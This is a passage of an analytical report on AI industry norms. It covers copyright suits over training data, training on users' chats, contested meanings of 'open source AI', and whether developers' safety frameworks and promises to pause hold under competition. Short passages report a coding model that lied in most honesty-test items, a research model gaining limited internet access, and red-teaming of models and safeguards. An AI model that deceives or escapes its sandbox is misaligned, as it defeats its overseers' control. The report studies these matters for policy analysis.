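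Ross's product returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no new text, so the ruling may not extend to chatbots. Copyright lawyers expected other courts to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Rights holders thought developers should be worried. Not all authors welcomed the decision. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, called it a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

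Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues that training on the lyrics is fair use and that its users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces. The judge seemed open to the fair use defence at one hearing in October 2026, but Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at a later one. In November she dismissed related claims covering more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again.

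European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, holding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that this counted as copying. A week earlier the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI, reasoning that an image model does not store copies of the pictures it was trained on. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that it took place in Britain.

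The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw American judges beginning to agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but disagreeing sharply on almost everything else. According to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the question was still unsettled on 5 November. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, treats the combined cases against OpenAI as the best chance yet to resolve it.

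### Legal and accepted

A court can declare a practice lawful without persuading anyone that it is right. When Publishers Weekly reported the Bartz ruling, it described training practices that had become standard in the technology industry despite the book trade's "full-throated condemnation". Developers copy one another's practices, but many of the people whose work they use still do not accept them.

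Developers have also paid for some of the material they say they may use for free. OpenAI signed licences with the Associated Press in 2023 and with News Corp in 2024. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI at the time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news sites that refused every major AI crawler except one, which they allowed because they had licensed their work to its developer.

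Such deals don't prove that developers feel obliged to pay. A licence also buys access to paywalled archives, a steady supply of news, and some protection from lawsuits. Most of the money goes to large publishers that can afford to sue, as one would expect if developers were paying to reduce legal risk. If they felt they owed payment to everyone whose work they used, they would pay small websites too.

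Surveys suggest support for requiring permission and payment for training data, though most of the responses come from people with something at stake. When the British government consulted on copyright and AI, 88% of those who answered its online survey wanted developers to license all copyrighted work. Only 3% supported the government's preference, an exception with an opt-out. People chose whether to respond, and creators had the most reason to, so these figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. In a 2025 study, Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists did not know about the file or could not edit it on the platforms they used.

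Companies can do something widely and still not want to defend it in public. How AI developers have handled piracy may be the strongest sign of what they themselves consider acceptable. Anthropic and Meta both took books from pirate libraries, but in court Anthropic focused on defending training, and it has since paid to end the dispute over the library.

### Training on users' own conversations

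Developers have also started training on their customers' conversations, a source they control. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on ordinary Claude users' chats unless they had sent feedback or its safety systems had flagged the conversation. It then changed its terms for consumer accounts, including paid ones, but not for business customers. Existing users saw a notice with a prominent button to accept the new terms and, below it, a smaller switch that allowed training and was already on. To keep using Claude, they had to choose by early October whether to allow training. If they allowed it, Anthropic would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

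Anthropic did tell people and let them refuse, which is more than most websites got. It said the data would improve its models and help it detect abuse. But Lawenda's figures suggest that default settings matter a lot. If chat users behave at all like shopkeepers, most will have left the setting unchanged, which is only weak evidence of what they wanted.

Anthropic's change brought it into line with its competitors. King and colleagues, who read the privacy policies of six leading American developers in 2025, found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception, and none of the others adopted its stricter practice before Anthropic abandoned it. Businesses were exempt from the change. Companies that buy AI services can negotiate and can take a large contract elsewhere, so developers ask them first, whereas individual users were given an opt-out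 instead.

### How the record does on the four tests

Developers want people to accept that they can train on data without permission. The tests therefore apply to the older expectation that a company should ask first, or at least not use data when told not to.

Outsiders still think developers are obliged to ask before copying and to respect refusals. Publishers, artists and music companies demand that every developer get permission, and EU law requires developers to respect a valid refusal. Developers have almost all stopped asking before they copy, but the largest ones say they will respect a refusal, and rivals copied OpenAI's opt-out within months. Companies accused of breaches make excuses or face penalties, as Perplexity's denial and Anthropic's settlement show. The old norm is weakest when following it would mean giving up valuable data. Developers can easily do without a small shop's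 product pages, but refusals cover a growing share of the best news writing, and compliance seems to fall as the rules get stricter.

Widespread use made training without permission standard practice, but not an accepted one. This record most supports the critics who think companies act first to settle the question. Developers took the data before courts or legislators had considered the practice, then offered an opt-out that owners had to find for themselves. But those critics would also expect the protests to fade, and blocking, lawsuits and demands for payment have all grown since 2023.

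The view that penalties matter explains where developers made concessions. They pay publishers that can sue, exempt the data of business customers that can leave, and settled piracy claims when the possible damages ran to tens of billions of dollars. Example and persuasion spread the opt-out, which required little sacrifice, but not Anthropic's refusal to train on chats, which would have required other developers to give up much more data.

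A final American ruling on chatbots that favoured the developers would help show why they buy licences for text they can already reach and why they obey robots.txt, because they would no longer have a legal reason to do either. If they continued to do both, an obligation to creators would be the likeliest explanation. If they let the licences lapse and sent their crawlers back to sites that refuse them, the threat of losing in court had been the reason. Researchers could check for the crawlers themselves by setting up websites, refusing crawlers in robots.txt, and recording which ones visit anyway.

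## Who decides what open AI means?

Most AI developers won't say exactly what data they trained on, yet many have described the resulting models as "open source". Programmers had spent decades giving that term a precise meaning and a good reputation. A company that could apply it to a model by meeting a looser standard would gain the reputation without persuading anyone to accept a new norm.

### From software to models

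Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains a definition of open source and approves licences that meet it. These licences must let anyone use, study, change and share the program for any purpose. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) points out that software is therefore either open source or not, with no degrees in between. If a company lets everyone except its competitors use its code, the software is not open source.

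An AI model is harder to classify because its responses depend on weights, billions of numbers that are produced by training rather than written by a person. People can learn very little by reading the weights. Anyone who wants to understand or rebuild the model also needs the training code and the data. A developer can publish or withhold the weights, code and data separately, and can attach any licence to what it publishes. The developers of the four models below all promoted them as open in 2023 or 2024.

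| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data | Licence on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Published | Published | Published | No limits on use |
| BloomZ (BigScience) | Published | Published | Described in detail | Bans harmful uses |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | Published | Withheld | Withheld | No limits on use |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | On request | Withheld | Withheld | Limits some uses and the largest companies |

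### GPT-2 and the case for holding back

Before companies argued over what "open" meant, OpenAI questioned whether developers should publish powerful models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write passable news stories. It released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, spam and impersonation. Over the following months it published two bigger versions while it looked for signs of misuse, and in November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI called this "staged release" and hoped it would start a discussion about publishing norms across the field.

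Other researchers did not wait. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. Withholding a model protects nobody once someone else has published a similar one, so a norm of restraint works only if almost every capable developer follows it.

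By November 2019 OpenAI had found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. Critics thought it had exaggerated the danger for publicity, while supporters could reply that delaying the full release had given people time to prepare. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through its own servers and did not release the weights. Withholding them limited misuse and gave OpenAI something to sell, so outsiders could no longer tell whether it was acting out of caution or commercial interest.

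### Llama's licence

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as "the next generation of our open source large language model". The Open Source Initiative replied in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The license banned certain uses and required the largest companies to ask Meta for permission.

Later versions kept both limits. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must request a licence, which Meta can refuse. Everyone else may use the model free of charge if they follow Meta's use policy and display "Built with Llama". If they use it to build and distribute another model, that model's name must begin with "Llama". Because Meta counts users only at the release date, the user limit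 affects a few companies that were already that large, including some of Meta's main competitors, but not a start-up that reaches that size later.

Meta argued that older definitions of open source did not capture the complexity of modern AI models. This is a fair point about training data but not about the licence, because a limit on users would also disqualify ordinary software, such as a text editor, from being open source.

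Other developers copied Meta's usage anyway. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) collected announcements from Mistral, 01.AI and Alibaba calling their models open source, and headlines in Wired and Fortune that repeated Meta's claim. They call this "open-washing", or taking credit for openness while withholding the information outsiders need to examine the model. They compare it to fair trade coffee. That movement began by getting farmers better terms, but Starbucks and Nestlé later adopted the label and, according to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, diluted its standards.

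If enough people accept a company's looser use of "open source", developers who meet the stricter standard can no longer use the term to distinguish themselves. Ali Farhadi, the director of the Allen Institute, was one of those developers. The Decoder quotes him saying of the Llama models that "we celebrate them" but "they are just not open source".

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (2024) published a definition of open source AI that October, after a year of public consultation. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data they can legally share. They must describe the rest of the data in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

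Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on existing models. Five passed, including OLMo and Google's T5. Llama 2, Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok failed. The volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass if its developer, BigScience, changed the licence.

The exception for unshareable data angered many open source developers, whose complaint is the title of a long thread on the OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. They see training data as part of what defines a model, much as source code defines a program. The OSI disagrees because people who modify a model usually train it further and don't need the original data. The law also often lets developers train on data they may not share, so the OSI expects that requiring developers to release the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

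The OSI has the better argument about changing a model, but a weaker one about studying it, which the OSI also promises in its definition. If a model does well on an exam, a researcher needs the training data itself to check whether the exam questions were in it. The exception also lets the developer judge what it can share, and a developer facing copyright suits has good reason to decide that it can share very little. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) reasonably concluded that the definition was most useful for stating clearly what is *not* open source.

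### Openness by degrees

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think any yes-or-no definition is a mistake, because it gives companies a single target for lobbying. They judge a model on fourteen points instead. Five concern what the developer has made available: the source code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Six concern documentation, including whether the developer has described the training data and published a peer-reviewed paper. The last three are the licence and two ways of accessing the model. Each point is scored 1 if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed.

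The researchers scored 40 text models described as open. OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third came with their weights and little else, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT, which was included as a closed model for comparison. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Of six image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open. Outsiders had been able to audit its training data and had found pornography and harmful stereotypes in it.

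A total score has its own weakness, because equal weighting makes a convenient software package count as much as the training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other weightings may suit other purposes. Their results also sometimes conflict with the OSI's. They found that BloomZ could substantially claim to be open source, but it fails the OSI's test because its licence bans some uses. Llama, the model that had made the question urgent, clearly fails to qualify as open source under both methods.

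### What an open model leaves closed

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper, that even a model that passed every test of openness might do little to spread power in the industry. Training a large model takes data centres, specialised chips and a lot of human labour to prepare data, and only a few companies can pay for all of these. Most developers also rely on software tools that came from Meta or Google. People who improve an open model may be doing unpaid work for its sponsor, and they often rent the computers they need from another large technology company.

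Mark Zuckerberg described the benefit to Meta similarly when he told investors that open source software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build other people's innovations into its products (Euronews, 2024).

Widder and his co-authors are still right about training, but their argument is weaker for people who only want to use a model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running a model with 816 billion weights on two desktop computers. A company that can do this, or choose among competing hosts, depends less on any one supplier. Chinese developers have also used open releases to take customers from the American leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness mainly protects the companies already ahead.

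### The European exemption

The term gained legal value when the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It exempts developers from this requirement if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. These developers still have to respect copyright and summarise their training data.

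In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), a letter the OSI put online, members of the European Parliament from several political groups asked the European Commission to rule that models like Llama did not qualify as open source. They were right that Llama's licence discriminates between users, but they overstated two points. They wrote that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other models, but the licence for version 3.2 allows this if developers follow the naming rule. They also wrote that anyone who built a highly successful system on Llama would need a special licence, but Meta counts users only when it releases the model.

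The Commission largely agreed with them that July, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence doesn't count as free and open-source if, for instance, it limits use to research or imposes different terms above a certain number of users. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Unlike the OSI, the Commission lets a developer qualify without publishing its training data. Mixtral's licence would pass, for example, though the model failed the OSI's test.

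The exemption helps frontier developers less because it doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion weights took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, under the limit, and the one with 405 billion took almost 3.7 × 10²⁵, well over it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption stops at about the point where frontier models begin.

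This is one reason to doubt the theory, examined in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025), that Meta insisted on the term to qualify for the EU exemption. Another is that Meta was already using the term in July 2023, before the EU had agreed on the law. Meta also refused to license the Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to people and companies based in the EU, according to the terms in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences. It would hardly have done that if the exemption were its main aim. The exemption may still have given Meta an extra reason to keep using the term.

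### The move to "open weights"

Euronews' *From a political shift to a more powerful AI* (2025) reported in April that Meta had begun calling Llama 4 "open weight" instead of "open source", after criticism that its models did not match the definition. But two weeks later, Willison was still describing Meta as attached to the old term.

OpenAI used the newer term, "open-weight", from the start when it released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. It placed no significant limits on their use but did not publish the training data. Still cautious about misuse, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model before release to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a determined user might achieve. They concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

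Competition from China had made the decision more pressing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at reasoning. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he thought his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on this question. In October 2026, Lambert (2026) counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that outranked the best Western one, excluding new models announced that week by two American developers, Meta and Reflection (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

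Only Meta had already published the weights of its new model, Muse Spark Open. Its Muse models show how much the word "open" can still cover:

- Muse Spark, from April 2026, was closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* notes that it was also Meta's first without open weights.
- Muse Glimmer, a small model from August, has a standard open source licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.
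- Muse Wonder, the most capable, is closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta cited security and performance.
- Muse Spark Open has public weights and a restrictive licence.

Companies that deploy Muse Spark Open need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds a limit, which Lambert gives as $20 million a month. They must also accept a use policy and display "Built with Muse". The old limit of 700 million users affected only a few very large companies, while this one would affect many medium-sized businesses. So Meta tightened its terms after it stopped calling its models open source. Meta now says that "many developers" can use the model for free, which is close to the OSI's description of Llama 2 as available to some users under some conditions. Its announcement uses "open-source" only for an app that the model helped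 to edit.

By July 2026, the term "open weights" had spread well beyond Meta. That month, eight days after the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model, Microsoft and Nvidia led an industry letter asking American policymakers to support open weights (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Amazon and later OpenAI. Google and Meta also signed. Willison read the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting such models on safety grounds.

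Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) calls models "open weight" and reserves "open source" for software. But it opens with the open source pioneers of the 1980s and presents open weights as the successor to their work. Like Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention, the letter makes requests only of governments, so Google and OpenAI could sign it while keeping their best models closed.

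Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open models but disputed the claim that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, according to Fortune (2026). He wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open or closed. The signatories conceded that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, which had worried OpenAI in 2019. Restraint is harder to achieve now because both American and Chinese developers would have to agree to it.

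"Open weights" has replaced "open source" in the statements of the largest American companies, but not everywhere. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) uses the older term, and European law still depends on it. The newer term describes more accurately what people can download, but it does not specify what they may do with it.

### How the record does on the four tests

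Here we test the older norm that a developer should call a model open source only if anyone may use, study, change and share it.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, approved a shared vocabulary for AI that the OSI had helped to write. Its "open source AI" category allows a developer to withhold training data only when sharing it is legally or technically impossible, according to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026). Users are less strict. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that members knew what was missing from most "open" releases but cared more about what they could do with the models.

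Rivals first copied Meta's loose usage and then, by 2026, mostly abandoned it in formal statements. Companies that breached the norm were publicly criticized and changed their wording, but none appears to have paid a fine for using the label. The norm was least effective where it was hard to follow. Giving up a word was easy, but the largest developers still don't publish the training data behind their leading models.

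Meta's early use of the term fits the critics' view that companies try to settle a question before anyone else can. Developers were using Llama, and the press was covering it, more than a year before the OSI had a definition for AI. But the critics would also expect objections to stop, and they continued. Fear of penalties does not explain Meta's retreat well either, since the retreat began three months before the Commission published its guidelines. Criticism seems to have worked because an organisation defended the older norm and anyone could compare its written definition with Meta's licence. Website owners who objected to AI training had a much vaguer rule to cite.

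Companies have decided whether to release weights more in response to competition than to any definition of open AI. OpenAI returned to open weights after DeepSeek's success. Meta kept its first frontier model closed, then opened a version of it after stronger models had overtaken it. If these companies believed they owed the public open models, they would be as willing to release their best models as their weaker ones.

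## Do company safety commitments hold when they become costly?

Meta could stop calling its models open source without losing customers. A promise to hold back a model until it is safe is much harder to keep, because the company may have to wait while its rivals release theirs. Frontier developers have made such promises since 2023, mostly in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards a model needs given its capabilities. These frameworks reflect the norm that a developer should write the rules before it builds the models they apply to. Anthropic published the first one and has done the most to explain why it later changed its mind about part of its framework.

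### The if-then design

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when AI models did little besides chat. It wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet, so it wrote if-then commitments that tied certain safeguards to certain dangerous abilities. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company would have to block such requests and make the model's weights harder to steal.

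The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more capable ones. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

A safety threshold only constrains a developer if it has to stop when it reaches the threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic accepted this somewhat indirectly in its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes. Under that policy, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company can't keep up with its own safety procedures.

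Anthropic hoped its policy would have four effects. Inside the company, safeguards would become a condition of launching a product, so staff would build them faster. Rivals would introduce similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could build alone, such as protection against foreign states' best hackers, governments would see the danger and help.

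Anthropic calls the second of these effects a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains that he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition for staff, customers and good press push rivals to copy it. He doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

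If Amodei is right, a developer that skips a safeguard loses engineers to one that has it, which would ease the free-rider problem. But the evidence is his own recollection, and a practice that attracts engineers may still be too expensive to copy. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

### How far the frameworks spread

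OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Some also copied one of Anthropic's safeguards, software that screens conversations for help with biological weapons.

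Anthropic's strongest competitors adopted the norm within eight months, whereas Microsoft's did not adopt its Tech Accord. Anthropic's example was only part of the reason. The major American developers also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would keep safety frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require them.

Companies also put very different amounts of effort into adopting the norm. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders. It finished a fuller version that August, six months after the deadline it had accepted, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

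### The safeguards Anthropic did pay for

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It has said that it applied the safeguards as a precaution when some of its models clearly approached a threshold without definitely passing it. To meet the new standard, it developed more accurate classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The policy worked as intended inside the company, but Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable. ASL-3 therefore tested whether the company would spend money on safety, without testing its willingness to give up its place among the leading AI companies.

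Anthropic also made ASL-3 slightly easier to meet that month. On 14 May it announced that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a foreign state's control. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be correct, but Anthropic changed the rule just as it was about to apply.

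Some of Anthropic's earlier behaviour gives a better impression. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Outsiders would probably not have noticed either lapse. By reporting them, Anthropic treated the policy as binding, though it also responded by extending the time allowed between tests from three months to six.

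### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 no longer implied that the company would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it separated Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry. Anthropic still promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. The old policy had required protection against theft by hostile governments at a higher safety level, but the new one made this a recommendation for all developers.

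One reason Anthropic gave was that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic could use this evidence to justify its own precautions but not to persuade anyone else to act.

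Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some future safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. This is the free-rider problem with the added claim that a lone pause would harm the public as well as Anthropic.

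The claim may be true, but every developer can make it, and it always favours carrying on. Anthropic also conceded in the same document that the situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too burdensome, not because it had already found it so.

The old design also gave the people who judged the tests a reason to find that a model was not dangerous, because the opposite finding could have forced the company to slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, a rule that hurts a company most when it answers honestly needs someone outside the company to check the answer, and the old policy did not provide for that.

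### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a real pause would have shown the world that a leading developer considered the danger serious, while a report that admits high risk and then defends a release would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the measures Anthropic added to make up for it.

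Those measures are Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Williams and Freund valued the reports because they cover some unreleased models that the company uses internally. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review of a report is required only in narrow circumstances.

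Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise it would not have kept. Their judgement about Anthropic is reasonable, but it is discouraging for the norm that specialists who followed these policies closely had never expected the most demanding part to hold.

Anthropic has so far kept the new promises that outsiders can check. It published a Risk Report in August 2026, which METR, an independent evaluator, later reviewed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways past its own biological weapons safeguards. These promises require work and some embarrassment, but none requires Anthropic to hold back a product.

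### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's old promise had always been weaker than it looked. Its first policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a footnote in the second policy made that exception much broader. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added similar exceptions to their frameworks in 2025.

| Framework | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
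| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless rival is about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must invest in making the case for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, after checking that risks have really changed and saying so publicly |
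| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt some measures itself |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every close rival has strong safeguards | Must delay its most capable models if its own safeguards fall short |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the exceptions. To use it, OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's clause has no such procedure. It describes some measures as recommendations to the whole industry because they do little good if only one company adopts them.

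Each clause is defensible alone, but together they make the industry's restraint fragile. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may relax its rules, which gives the next company a reason to relax its own. This is Granovetter's model of riots in reverse, because each company holds back only while enough others do.

Anthropic's 2026 version has the opposite problem, since it commits to less at first and promises more only if others improve or fall behind. If every developer adopted that rule, all of them could wait indefinitely for someone else to go first. Neither condition covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

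### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and did not restore the promise. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company already could. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

Some revisions changed the thresholds themselves. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing. By July, it covered only models that could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the change reflects the threat more accurately. The higher level of expertise probably makes the threshold harder to reach, but the new wording also includes weapons somewhat less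 destructive than the old wording required.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been even harder to settle, and Anthropic is still defining it as its models approach it. Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic added in July that AI would not cross the threshold if it only made up for a slowdown from other causes. That November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This finding does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the July wording also requires Anthropic to compare the overall pace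 of progress with its earlier record.

### How other developers explained apparent breaches

Gallagher describes three cases from the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In one, from February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. According to the Midas Project, this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

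Google upgraded its Deep Think mode the same month. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google said was the underlying model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied, then said Google had carried out more. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the Midas Project suspected the upgraded Deep Think had been running on that model from the start.

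xAI's case is the plainest. Its framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

These companies disputed only how their safety frameworks applied. None said that frameworks were pointless or that it could ignore its own. But each was interpreting a rule it had written itself, and its product was already on sale. A framework gives critics specific grounds for complaint, but nobody had the authority to settle the complaint before release.

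### OpenAI's pauses

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, OpenAI stopped some of its most important work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was developing, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework.

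OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. When it announced the halt on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring system also added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored.

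The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended on 1 October. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. After the pause, OpenAI ran frontier training without live internet access.

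The August pause is the best evidence that a written threshold can slow a company down. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the critical level, it required stricter monitoring and held back many tasks until they met the new security standard. But an incident had already exposed weaknesses in its systems, and the September pause also followed a failure. OpenAI also chose when to restart, so the pauses are better evidence of how it responds to accidents than of whether it would delay a product for a year because a model reached a dangerous threshold.

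### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic at first said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and pointed to its 186-page Risk Report. It said this days before OpenAI's August announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's decision to explain why it wasn't pausing is some evidence of a norm.

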